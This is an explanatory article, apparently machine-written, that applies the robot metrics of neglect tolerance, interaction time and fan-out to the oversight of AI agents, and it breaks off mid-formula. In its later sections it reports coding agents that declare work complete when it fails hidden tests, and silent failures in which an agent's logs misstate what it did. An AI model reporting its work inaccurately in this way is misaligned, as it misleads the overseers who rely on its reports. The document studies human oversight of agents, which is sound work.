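# Neglect tolerance and interaction time as measures of AI agent autonomy

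## What neglect tolerance and interaction time measure

Neglect tolerance and interaction time measure how much human attention a robot needs. Researchers in human-robot interaction introduced them in the early 2000s for operators who have other work besides watching a robot. Neglect tolerance is how a robot's performance declines while its operator attends to other things. Interaction time is how long the returning operator needs to get the robot working well again. For practical purposes, a robot is more autonomous when its performance declines more slowly and its operator needs less time to restore it.

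In the simplest case, one operator works with one robot that is out of sight. The operator follows the robot on a screen, usually through a camera picture or a map, and sends instructions over a communication link. Software on the robot combines those instructions with sensor readings to control the motors. The operator's input can range from constant joystick steering, in teleoperation, to no instructions, with a fully autonomous robot.

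*Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) describes a control system with several settings along this range. With the joystick, the operator gave a desired direction and the robot balanced it against the risk of hitting something. With waypoints, the operator placed markers on a map and the robot drove from one to the next. A looser setting let the operator mark regions as interesting or dangerous, which influenced where the robot wandered but didn't fully determine its path. At full autonomy, the robot wandered and mapped its surroundings. It could do this for a long time without help, but it did little that anyone had asked it to do.

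Most forms of control between direct joystick operation and full autonomy are supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes this as people setting the starting conditions for a computer, monitoring it and adjusting it now and then, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and actuators. Its examples include power plants and modern aircraft. Neglect tolerance concerns the periods when the machine acts on its own, between the times a person sets goals or steps in.

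### The neglect curve and the performance threshold

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), explain the idea with a simple robot that must travel from one corner of a field to a target in the opposite corner, with trees and rocks in the way. The operator gives it a compass direction, and it drives that way until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. With an odometer, it can also stop after a set distance. Its performance at any moment is how fast it is making progress toward the target.

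One possible route has three straight segments. The operator sets the first direction, turns to other work, and ideally comes back just as the robot reaches the first turning point. In practice the robot may drift to one side and hit a tree, or a faulty odometer may end the segment early or late. On any single segment, performance stays level for a while and then drops abruptly to zero. The drop comes at a different time on each segment, so averaging over many segments gives a line that slopes down smoothly. This line is the neglect curve, which plots average performance against the time since the robot last had human attention.

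The averaging is easy to write down. If the robot travels at speed $v$ and stops at some uncertain time $T$, its average performance $t$ seconds after the last command is

$$\bar{P}(t) = v \cdot \Pr(T > t),$$

that is, full speed multiplied by the chance that it is still moving. Olsen and Goodrich assume that the distance to an obstacle follows a bell curve around some mean, which is enough to give the sloping shape.

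An operator who wants to know when to return to the robot needs a single time rather than a curve. To get one, someone chooses a performance threshold, the lowest performance they will accept, and the neglect time is the time at which the curve crosses it. The same robot among the same trees can therefore have different neglect times, depending on the threshold. Suppose its stopping times average 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. If the supervisor accepts half of full speed, on average, the neglect time is 20 seconds. It is about 15 seconds if they require 90 percent, and about 25 if they accept 10 percent.

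*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the expected time that an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold. Taken literally, that means timing each run until it fails and averaging the times. For the simple robot, this gives 20 seconds at every threshold, because each run goes from full speed to zero in one step. Reading the time off the averaged curve instead gives 15 seconds at the strict threshold. An operator who returns after 20 seconds will find the robot standing still in about half of runs.

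The performance curve for a joystick-driven robot starts high and falls almost vertically. *Neglect Tolerant Teaming* (Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson, 2003) reports experiments in which performance under teleoperation fell to zero after about half a second of neglect, because people took their hands off the joystick to use the mouse. A fully autonomous robot has a flat curve, usually at a lower level. If the curve lies above the threshold, the operator can stay away indefinitely. If it lies below, the neglect time is zero, even though neglect doesn't reduce the robot's performance. Whether a robot is worth leaving alone therefore depends on the threshold as well as on how well the robot tolerates neglect.

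The surroundings also affect the curve. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a field of thousands of trees and rocks would not change the curve as long as the obstacles were no closer together, because the robot would still meet one about as often. Packing them more densely would shorten the neglect time even if the robot stayed the same. A neglect time measured in one place therefore applies only to that robot in that kind of place.

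Two of their cautions concern the measure of performance. Slowing the simple robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach a stopping point, but the robot also takes longer to reach the target. Momentary performance can also mislead, because the curve would show a robot doing well while it quickly closes the distance to its target, even if it is driving into a dead end and will have to back out.

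### The cost of coming back

Interaction time begins when the operator turns back to the robot. Crandall and colleagues define it as the expected time a person must interact with a robot to bring it to peak performance. The operator may spend very little of that time on the controls. Olsen and Goodrich divide the work into choosing which robot or task to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do next, and turning the plan into commands. The robot in the field needs only a compass heading, but the operator must first find it on the map, see that it has stopped against a tree, and decide which way around to send it. This takes longer when the operator sees only the view from a front-mounted camera, because they must remember what is beside and behind the robot or look again.

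An observer cannot tell when an operator starts thinking about a robot, so interaction time is hard to measure directly. Olsen and Goodrich therefore often use interaction effort, a unitless substitute that they compute from other measurements and use only to compare interfaces.

While the operator is catching up, the robot gets no help. Crandall and colleagues call this period the switching interval and note that performance may keep falling during it, so the operator has to turn back before performance reaches the threshold. If performance would reach the threshold after 15 seconds without help, and the operator needs 4 seconds to grasp what the robot is doing, the operator has about 11 seconds for other things.

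The threshold affects interaction time too. A lower threshold lets the supervisor stay away longer, but the robot's performance drops further in the meantime, and Crandall and colleagues observe that each interaction may then take longer. A robot's design can also lengthen both times. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes descriptions of its world and its orders in formal logic and reasons from them unaided. It might run for a long time on one set of instructions, but writing them could take so much effort that the operator has less free time than before.

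Researchers define neglect tolerance differently. Olsen and Goodrich first use the term for the decline in performance over time and then, a paragraph later, for the time that passes before performance reaches the threshold. Crandall and colleagues define it as the pair of neglect time and interaction time, because a person with several tasks needs to know both. A review by Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018), *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, lists other definitions, including a machine's idle period and its time to catch up. From here on, neglect tolerance means the curve of declining performance over time, neglect time means the time at which that curve reaches a given threshold, and interaction time is a separate quantity.

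### Where the metrics came from

Goodrich, Olsen and their colleagues at Brigham Young University developed the metrics because they wanted one person to be able to run several robots. In a 2001 paper, they drew on research on communication delay, which they put at around 45 minutes between Earth and Mars, 5 seconds between Earth and the Moon, and half a second between their own laptop and robot. They reasoned that an operator who turns from robot A to robot B voluntarily imposes a delay on robot A, so methods for controlling machines across long delays should also help with neglected machines nearby. They drew the first version of the neglect curve to illustrate this.

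Olsen and Goodrich call robots that need no human intervention an interesting but "ultimately marginal goal". They wanted "effective servants", devices that let people get more done with each minute of attention. *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2003) treats a robot's usefulness to its user as the measure of its intelligence. Crandall and Goodrich were also sceptical of robots described as fully autonomous, because these often needed reprogramming or re-engineering when they failed. Olsen and Goodrich count that labour as a demanding form of interaction, so a robot that runs unattended for an afternoon after a month of engineering has not saved its maker much attention. The same group derived two further measures from neglect time and interaction time. Attention demand is the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, and fan-out is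 the number of robots one person can keep working at once.

By 2006 the idea had wider backing. In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues included neglect tolerance in a proposed common toolkit as a useful general measure of robot autonomy. The group included Goodrich and came from seven institutions, among them NASA and the US Naval Research Laboratory. They cautioned that the measure combines the effects of task difficulty, robot capability, the interface and the user, so it gives an overall figure for autonomy but cannot show how a robot fails.

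Olsen and Goodrich ran into this problem in their own experiments. Users often saw that a robot was heading for a dead end and stepped in before its measured performance had dropped. Those who did not trust the robot stepped in much sooner. If an experimenter counts neglect time from one instruction to the next, the same robot scores as less autonomous with a nervous operator than with a relaxed one. Placing the robot at random and timing it until it stops avoids this, but leaves out the operator, whose attention the metric was meant to help save. It is hard to see how one number could measure both the robot's own ability and the attention it demands from its operator.

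### From robots to AI agents

Software now does much of the work that people leave machines to do unattended. A language model, a program that generates text in response to text, becomes an AI agent when other software connects it to tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

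The model uses its tools in a loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for Codex, the company's coding agent. The model requests a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead. A turn is everything from the user's request to that message. The message may report finished work or ask a question, and either way control returns to the user. A check-in is any moment when a person looks at an agent's work, or answers or redirects the agent. Check-ins can happen at the end of a turn or, if the person interrupts, in the middle of one.

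A turn resembles one segment of the simple robot's route, in that the person gives a direction, leaves, and comes back when the machine has stopped. Turns vary in length much more than anything in the robot laboratory. Anthropic reported that the median turn in its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

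These figures record how long agents ran, which may be longer than anyone could safely have ignored them. Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a more capable model could finish the same work sooner. Conversely, slowing down Olsen and Goodrich's robot lets it be left alone for longer without making it more capable.

The simple robot and the coding agent are least alike when they fail. The robot stands still, and an operator can see this by glancing at the map. A coding agent also stops at the end of its turn, but it may have reported the work as complete when it is wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), subtitled "Why Coding Agents Cannot Be Left Alone", examines cases in which a model submitted work as complete and the code then failed tests hidden from the model. Checks that an agent could run without those tests, such as its own test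 suite or a review by another model, were far from reliable in showing whether the code was correct.

The operator in the field of trees could time how long the robot ran before it stopped and how long restarting it took, then plan other work around those two numbers. Can a person use the same two quantities to decide how long to leave an AI agent alone?

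## The equations linking unattended time, operator time and number of robots

An operator looking after a single robot works with it for the interaction time, $IT$, then leaves it alone and does something else for the neglect time, $NT$. The operator returns when the robot's performance reaches the threshold. Each cycle lasts $IT + NT$, and the standard equations describe how the operator's time is divided within it.

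### From two times to a number of robots

Attention demand is the share of the cycle that goes to the robot, and free time is the share left over:

$$\text{attention demand} = \frac{IT}{IT + NT}, \qquad \text{free time} = 1 - \frac{IT}{IT + NT} = \frac{NT}{IT + NT}.$$

Olsen and Goodrich wrote these formulas with interaction effort instead of interaction time. Effort has no units, so calculating the actual share of the operator's time requires interaction time, measured in the same units as neglect time.

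If one robot takes up a fifth of the operator's time, five such robots take up all of it. Fan-out is therefore one divided by attention demand:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{IT + NT}{IT} = 1 + \frac{NT}{IT}.$$

Crandall and colleagues reach the same formula by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. While the first robot runs unattended, the operator has time for $NT/IT$ interactions with other robots. The 1 in the formula counts the first robot. In their illustration, three interactions fit, so the operator can manage four robots. Any fraction left over is spare time, because it is too short for another interaction.

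Suppose the neglect time is 20 minutes and the interaction time is 5 minutes. Attention demand is 5/25, or 0.2, free time is 0.8, and fan-out is 5. The operator works with robot A for the first five minutes, then with B, C, D and E for five minutes each, and gets back to A at minute 25, 20 minutes after leaving it. With a sixth robot, the operator would get back to each robot five minutes too late.

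Either doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes or halving the interaction time to 2.5 minutes raises fan-out to 9, because fan-out depends only on the ratio between them. It does not reach 10 because the 1 in the formula does not double. With the longer neglect time, the operator visits each robot every 45 minutes, and with the shorter interaction time, every 22.5 minutes. A robot that failed just after the operator left would therefore stand idle about twice as long in the first team. Olsen and Goodrich concentrate on shortening interactions because they regard neglect time as mainly a matter of the robot's ability, so an interface designer can do more about interaction time.

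The formulas also work backwards, which helps because interaction time is hard to measure directly:

$$IT = NT \cdot \frac{1 - \text{free time}}{\text{free time}}, \qquad IT = \frac{NT}{\text{fan-out} - 1}.$$

With a neglect time of 20 minutes, a free time of 0.8 or a fan-out of 5 gives an interaction time of 5 minutes. Free time is also hard to observe, so Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving the operator a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and using the score on it as a substitute. The calculation then gives interaction effort rather than minutes, and they warn against comparing effort computed from free time with effort computed from fan-out.

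Fan-out also depends on the performance threshold, because a supervisor who accepts worse performance from each robot can run more of the same robots. The simple robot in the field of trees had a neglect time of about 15 seconds under a strict threshold and about 25 seconds under a lenient one. If each interaction takes 5 seconds either way, fan-out is 4 under the strict threshold and 6 under the lenient one.

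### Robots handled and robots active

In 2004 Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, rewrote the equation using activity time, $AT$. This is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command, until it finishes, gets stuck or receives a new command. It includes any time when the operator is watching. Their version is

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{AT}{IT}, \qquad AT = O \cdot IT + NT,$$

where $O$, the overlap, is the share of the interaction time in which the robot is also active. Putting the second formula into the first gives

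$$\text{fan-out} = O + \frac{NT}{IT}.$$

Olsen and Wood illustrate the overlap with two extremes. A car is almost always moving while its driver steers, so $O$ is 1. The driver can hardly look away, so activity time is barely longer than interaction time and fan-out is about 1, meaning that one person can drive one car. A factory robot does nothing during setup, so $O$ is 0, but it may then run for days or months. If setup takes a day and the robot runs for 30 days, its fan-out is 30.

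The 2004 formula equals $1 + NT/IT$ when $O$ is 1. When $O$ is 0, it gives one robot fewer, because it counts only the active robots, while the original formula counts all the robots the operator handles. For example, if each robot in the team of five, with 20-minute neglect times and 5-minute interactions, stands still while the operator attends to it, then at any moment one robot is waiting for instructions and four are working. The original formula gives five and the 2004 formula gives four. Olsen and Wood also counted active robots when they measured fan-out. They gave people more robots than they could use and counted, at regular intervals, how many were making progress.

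Activity time and neglect time differ when an operator doesn't trust the robot. Olsen and Wood give the example of someone who watches a robot in case its faulty odometer makes it overshoot. The robot is working by itself, but the operator isn't free. Suppose the robot stands still for 5 minutes of instructions and then runs for 20 minutes, and the operator watches the first 10. If watching counts as interaction, $IT$ is 15 minutes, $NT$ is 10, and $O$ is two thirds. Activity time is 20 minutes with or without the watching, so a log of how long the robot ran wouldn't show the difference, but the number of active robots that one person can sustain falls from 4 without the watching to 1.33 with it.

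### Why neglect time alone misleads

The table below gives numerical examples of Olsen and Goodrich's two warnings about long neglect times, the slowed-down robot and the robot that takes its orders in formal logic. One unit of output is what the original robot produces when it works without a break. Each team has as many robots as fan-out allows, and they keep working while the operator attends to them, so $O$ is 1.

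| Machine | NT (minutes) | IT (minutes) | Attention demand | Fan-out | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 | 5 |
| More capable, same speed | 40 | 5 | 0.11 | 9 | 9 |
| Original at half speed | 40 | 5 | 0.11 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Laborious instructions | 60 | 30 | 0.33 | 3 | 3 |

The more capable machine and the slowed one have the same neglect time, attention demand and fan-out, but a team of the more capable machines produces twice as much. Slowing the machines lets the operator run nine instead of five, but total output falls from 5 units to 4.5.

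The size of the loss depends on the overlap. If a machine runs at a fraction $s$ of its original speed, its neglect time becomes $NT/s$, and the output of the whole team is

$$s \left( O + \frac{NT}{s \cdot IT} \right) = sO + \frac{NT}{IT}.$$

Slowing down reduces only the first term, the work machines do while the operator attends to them. If they stand still during that time, output is 4 units at either speed, but the slower team needs nine machines to produce it. The longer neglect time gains nothing in either case. Olsen and Goodrich allow that a slower robot might do better if the aim were to study the rocks and trees along the way instead of reaching the target.

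The machine with laborious instructions has the longest neglect time in the table and the lowest fan-out. It runs unattended three times as long as the original, but each set of instructions takes six times as long to write. Attention demand falls only if neglect time grows by a larger factor than interaction time. An hour of unattended work does not by itself save operator time, because the half hour spent preparing it could have been used to instruct six of the original machines.

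### Why interaction time grows with the number of robots

The fan-out formula treats interaction time as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich doubt that it is. They divide an interaction into four parts and expect the first two, choosing a robot and regaining context, to take longer as the team grows.

An operator with several robots must look over the team to find one that needs help. Olsen and Goodrich estimate that this effort grows in proportion to the number of robots or to its logarithm, and that finding the robot that needs help most could take effort proportional to the number times its logarithm. Going from 4 robots to 16 would multiply the effort by 4, 2 or 8, respectively.

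Software can choose which robot the operator attends to next. It can present each robot in turn, as some security systems cycle through their cameras, but then a robot in trouble has to wait its turn. It can also send the operator to whichever robot seems to need the most help, but this can be worse than taking turns if the software measures need poorly. For example, software that looks for lack of progress will keep returning the operator to a robot with a broken wheel that would be better abandoned.

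Each extra robot makes regaining context harder, because it gives the operator another situation to keep in mind and short-term memory holds only a few. A mixed team is harder still, because the operator must also recall what each kind of robot can do. Having software select the next robot doesn't remove this difficulty and may add to it, since the operator starts without knowing why that robot was picked. Olsen and Goodrich think regaining context is probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

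The other two parts, planning and giving the command, depend less on the number of robots. Planning is harder when the task is difficult and easier when the robot can work out some of the route itself. It also depends on how well the operator understands the robot, because people ignore abilities they find obscure and set more cautious goals, which shortens the robot's neglect time. Most of the effort of giving the command goes into translating an intention, such as going around a tree, into settings the interface accepts.

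An example shows how much the first two parts can matter. Suppose an interaction takes 5 minutes with one robot, and each additional robot adds half a minute to every interaction. With a neglect time of 20 minutes, the operator can manage four robots, one fewer than the constant-time formula predicts. In a team of four, each interaction takes 6.5 minutes, so the operator can attend to the other three robots in 19.5 minutes, just within the neglect time. With a fifth robot, each interaction would take 7 minutes, and attending to the other four would take 28. Doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes raises the number of robots to six, while the formula predicts nine. If interaction time kept growing at this rate, a very large team would need about four times the neglect time to double in size.

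Crandall and colleagues predict fan-out from neglect and interaction times that they measure one robot at a time, with a second task to draw the operator away. These measurements include the time the operator needs to return from other work, but not the time needed to decide which of several robots to help. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) treats this decision time as a separate quantity, the switching time.

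### Teams of different robots

When the robots differ, there is no single ratio from which to compute fan-out. The operator has to check a particular team instead. Crandall and colleagues ask whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to interact with the rest of the team. For robots numbered $1$ to $n$, the condition is

$$NT_i \ge \sum_{j \ne i} IT_j \quad \text{for every robot } i.$$

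If the robots are identical, this becomes $NT \ge (n-1)\,IT$, which is the fan-out formula again.

In a hypothetical team of three robots, robot A has a neglect time of 20 minutes and an interaction time of 5, robot B has 12 and 4, and robot C has 8 and 2. While A runs alone, the operator needs 6 minutes for B and C, which is within A's neglect time of 20. While B runs alone, A and C need 7 minutes, which is within B's 12. But while C runs alone, A and B need 9 minutes, and C's neglect time is only 8. The team fails because of C, even though C takes the least time to serve. Adding one minute to C's neglect time would fix the problem, and so would an interface that cut a minute from the interaction time of A or B.

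Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, used a looser test, which requires the robots' attention demands to total no more than 1. Here the demands are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2, a total of 0.65, so the same team passes and leaves 35% of the operator's time free.

The two tests disagree because the stricter one assumes that the operator visits every robot once per round. An operator who repeated the sequence A, C, B, C would never leave C for more than 5 minutes, A for more than 8 or B for more than 9, so all three robots would stay above their thresholds. But the looser test can pass a team that no schedule can keep above its thresholds, because it checks only whether the operator has enough time overall. Whether the operator can reach each robot in time also depends on the individual unattended and interaction times. If A ran for 40 minutes and then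 needed 10 minutes of attention, its attention demand would still be 0.2 and the total still 0.65, but C would drop below its threshold every time the operator attended to A, unless the operator broke off halfway.

The 2003 paper also treats each robot's threshold as a choice. A stricter threshold raises that robot's average performance but leaves less attention for the others. The team's predicted performance is the highest average that any combination of thresholds can reach while the robots' attention demands total no more than 1.

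### What the equations assume

All these formulas assume that the operator serves one robot at a time, that the robots' tasks are independent, that the surroundings stay equally difficult, and that average times describe individual runs well enough. The neglect and interaction times must also come from the task being analyzed.

The equations assume that the operator serves one robot at a time, so they do not cover commands to a group. If a single instruction sends six robots across a field in formation, the operator no longer has a separate interaction with each robot, and the formation behaves more like one large robot.

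Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Two robots pushing the same heavy box are not independent, because the box stops or turns when either one does. Robots can also affect each other just by sharing a space. Olsen and Goodrich describe robots that all start in one corner of the field and get in each other's way. They also point out that a field with two targets never needs more than two robots, whatever the fan-out. The formula gives the limit set by the operator's attention, but the task may not have enough useful work for that many robots.

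Crandall and colleagues note that if the world doesn't change, a robot's average performance over one cycle of attention and neglect equals its long-run average. But if the trees are denser in the second half of a field, neglect times measured in the first half will be too long for the second.

Even when the averages are correct, the formula can overestimate how many robots are working, because neglect times vary. Suppose the five robots with an average neglect time of 20 minutes run for 10 minutes half the time and 30 minutes the other half. The operator still returns to each robot after 20 minutes. By then, half of the robots have been idle for 10 minutes, and the other half could have run for another 10. If robots also stand still during interactions, an average of three are working at any moment, rather than the four given by the formula.

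An operator who responds to requests for help instead of following a rota will sometimes get several calls at once. Mau and Dolan's *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* criticises the fan-out estimate on these grounds and shows that the order in which the robots are helped then affects total downtime. If one robot needs 10 minutes of help and another needs 5, their combined downtime is 25 minutes when the longer job goes first and 20 when the shorter one does. Later researchers added waiting times to the formula, and *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposed a new model that accounts for the human side.

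In *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau (2007) found that in practical situations the maximum team size is always at least as large as fan-out. This conflicts with the intuition that variation can only reduce the number of robots a person can manage, probably because the two rest on different ideas of what managing a team means. If every robot must stay above its threshold, uneven run times force the operator to keep some attention in reserve, so the team has to be smaller. If robots may wait and only the total amount of work counts, uneven run times also leave the operator with moments when no robot needs help, and the operator can use those moments to manage an extra robot.

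## Applying the definitions to an AI agent's run

To calculate neglect time, we need a measure of performance at each moment, a threshold, a unit of time and a clear end to acceptable work. For the simple robot in the field of trees, performance is its speed towards the target, a stopwatch measures the time, and the work ends when the robot stops. The supervisor only has to choose the threshold. Much less of this is available when an AI agent is writing a program or booking a trip.

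Performance is hardest to judge partway through a run. A half-written program may fail every test and still be on course, and an agent that has marked nine of ten steps as done may have been wrong since the second. An experimenter can score every step if the right answers are available in advance. Mittal (2026) did this in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* with synthetic tasks, such as tracking several account balances through a series of operations. In ordinary use, someone has to look at the work so far, which already counts as a check-in.

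The threshold can be unclear too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people review the work of agents that booked trips, filled shopping carts and edited images. One agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants struggled to say whether this was a mistake.

A workable substitute is to count a run as acceptable until the agent makes a mistake that it does not correct and that would make the result unacceptable. Performance is then 1 until that mistake and 0 from then on, so acceptable work ends at a definite point, although a person may be able to identify that point only afterwards.

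### Three endings of an unattended run

Some runs finish the job acceptably. The others end when the agent stops and asks, fails visibly or fails silently.

An agent stops and asks when it needs something from a person. Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent systems and found that those that could pause did so because they could not continue, for example without a password or payment details. They did not pause to ask whether the work so far was right. An agent fails visibly when it crashes, reports an error or produces output that the surrounding software cannot interpret. In Mittal's experiments, 21 percent of runs contained at least one turn with uninterpretable output, although a supervisor would see it only if the software reported it.

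In a silent failure, performance drops below the threshold and neither the agent nor its display reports the drop. In one trip that Zhou and colleagues studied, the agent's activity list recorded a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected.

An agent that has asked a question or crashed is like the robot that has halted at a tree. The work has stopped, the operator can see this with a glance at the screen, and a late response loses only the time the agent sat idle. The agent with the wrong date keeps working, and the operator sees the same steady progress as before. It may book a hotel, a taxi and a restaurant for July 9th, and each booking adds to what someone must later undo.

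The detection delay is the time between a failure and the moment a person learns of it. If someone checks every 20 minutes and failures are equally likely at any moment, the delay averages 10 minutes, provided they notice each failure at the next check. Reviewers can miss errors, though. In 5 of the 40 trials that Zhou and colleagues ran with eight participants, the reviewer did not identify an error in the agent's work. In three of these, which used the cooking game Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong but could not find where the problem began, because they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

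Silent failure also makes turn duration, the easiest measure of unattended time, unreliable. If an agent goes wrong in minute 5 and reports success in minute 45, its turn duration is 45 minutes, but its neglect time on that run is only 5 minutes.

### Early transfers to software agents

Researchers applied neglect curves to software soon after Goodrich and colleagues drew them for robots. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) worked on Electric Elves, a system that helped a research group at the University of Southern California for more than six months. Each member had a software assistant, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and volunteered its user to give talks. Friday often lacked information, such as whether its user would reach a meeting on time. It could decide by itself, ask a user who might not reply, or delay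 the decision by telling the others that the meeting would start late. Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected benefit of different sequences of these actions, weighing the quality of the decision against the harm caused by waiting for it.

Scerri and colleagues then described the robot's four control settings in the same terms. Joystick control left every decision with the operator. Waypoint control did too, but delays reduced performance less. When the operator marked regions of interest, the robot could choose its own waypoints if none arrived, and at full autonomy it made every decision. They plotted calculated performance against how unlikely the operator was to respond promptly, instead of against the time since the robot last had attention. The curves had the same general shapes as the measured ones. This is weak support for the model, since they took some of its values, such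 as the lower quality of waypoint guidance, from the robot experiments themselves.

The simple robot waits for its operator, whereas Friday could stop waiting and act. Friday's decision rules made it ask less often as the expected wait for a reply grew, and it stopped asking altogether when that wait was long enough. A log of Friday's behaviour could therefore show long unattended periods because the user answered slowly, even if Friday made bad decisions.

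How long an agent can work alone is a separate question from how long its users want to leave it alone. In *Workflow Complexity for Collaborative Interactions*, IBM researchers Talamadupula, Srivastava and Kephart (2017) rated the neglect tolerance people would want in six kinds of work they might share with software. They rated it high for scheduling meetings and planning medical treatment, and low for booking travel and evaluating job candidates. These ratings were their own judgements of typical cases, not measurements. They warned that a high rating is not good in itself. Medical staff, for instance, may prefer a less independent agent, while people arranging a meeting may not need to see every step.

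### Neglect time as a survival curve

The neglect curve for the simple robot was its speed multiplied by the chance that it was still moving. If an acceptable run scores 1 and any other run scores 0, the speed drops out and only the chance remains:

$$S(t) = \Pr(T > t),$$

where $T$ is the time at which a run stops being acceptable. Statisticians call this a survival curve. The performance threshold becomes a required reliability $p$, and the neglect time is the value of $t$ at which $S(t)$ has fallen to $p$.

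The simplest survival curve has a constant failure rate, like radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed it for agents, using data from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and compared their success with how long people needed for the same tasks. Ord's reasoning was that a long task contains many smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. An agent then has a half-life $h$, the length of task that it completes half the time, and

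$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad t_p = h \cdot \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5},$$

where $t_p$ is the neglect time at reliability $p$.

An agent that completes half of the four-hour tasks it attempts has a neglect time of about 77 minutes at 80 percent reliability, 18 minutes at 95 percent and 3.5 minutes at 99 percent. These figures are in human task time, the time a skilled person would need to do the work. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person would finish 77 minutes of this work in under 8 minutes of clock time.

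Crandall and colleagues' definition requires averaging the times to failure, which gives a very different figure for the same agent, about 5.8 hours. By then, only 37 percent of runs are still acceptable. The average was a fair guide to when to return to robots that stopped at roughly predictable times, but it is a poor one when the failure rate is constant, because many runs fail early and a few last very long.

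If the failure rate is constant, an agent's past success does not change its chance of failing next. When a person checks after 77 minutes and finds the work sound, the agent again has an 80 percent chance of getting through the next 77 minutes without failing. About half of runs will still fail somewhere over three such stretches, but checking after each one lets the person find the failure and avoid building on it.

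### Whether the failure rate changes during a run

Ord presented the constant rate as a rough starting assumption. It implies that the task length an agent can handle at 80 percent reliability is 0.32 times the length at 50 percent. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its data at the time, were 15 minutes at 80 percent and 59 minutes at 50 percent. Ord judged the resulting ratio of 0.25 to be within the margin of error.

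*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. A reanalysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter lets the failure rate rise or fall. For every model the fitted rate fell as tasks got longer, and the parameter clustered around 0.6, where 1 would mean a constant rate. For the agent with the four-hour half-life, a value of 0.6 cuts the neglect time to about 36 minutes at 80 percent reliability, 3 minutes at 95 percent and 12 seconds at 99 percent. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better, but Ord notes that it puts the task length for 99 percent reliability about 20 times higher than the Weibull does. The data are not enough to tell which curve is right, so neglect times at high reliability are very uncertain.

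Ord's new conclusion is also in doubt. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of this kind cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task, because each point on them comes from different tasks. Suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks and has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour on the other half. Across all tasks, 25 percent of runs fail in the first hour, but only 17 percent of the survivors fail in the second. The overall rate falls because many runs on the tasks it can fail drop out early, even though the failure rate within each task stays constant.

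Running the same task more than once gives a better test. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, because the total exposure is the same. If the rate rises within a task, the pair of short runs succeeds more often, because the second hour of the long run is riskier than the first. Zhao applied this comparison to two public releases of METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in the older release, runs launched in separate batches suggested a rising rate. In the newer release, results for three of the five strong models that allowed the same comparison also suggested a rising rate, but none of ten models showed one clearly when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

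The test works only if a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are also harder per minute for an agent, they would produce the same data even with no change during a run. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths.

Mittal came closer to observing single runs, and found that the share of correct steps fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third. Mittal interprets this drop as a rising failure rate, but agents in the study rarely recovered from errors, so many steps in the last third were wrong only because of an earlier mistake. Most of the nine models were also small or old by late 2026, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

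One of Mittal's tasks shows how badly a short test can mislead. The agent had to follow a chain of links, each of which it could find only by inspecting the one before. The model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with chains of two and four links, 87 percent of the time with eight, and 13 percent with sixteen. A constant failure rate per link, fitted to the eight-link result, would have predicted 76 percent success with sixteen.

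A supervisor can still use METR's curves to estimate the chance of success on a new task of a given length, but not to decide whether an agent that has worked well for an hour should then be left alone for longer.

### A reliability buffer divided by drift

The survival curve follows one run to its first failure. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, instead considers a system that handles a continuing flow of tasks, such as software in which one model writes code, another reviews it and automated tests check the result. Here the question is how long the average quality of the output stays above the required level without human intervention. Azevedo calls this the autonomy time. In simplified symbols, it is

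$$A = \frac{C - q - \lambda H}{\mu}.$$

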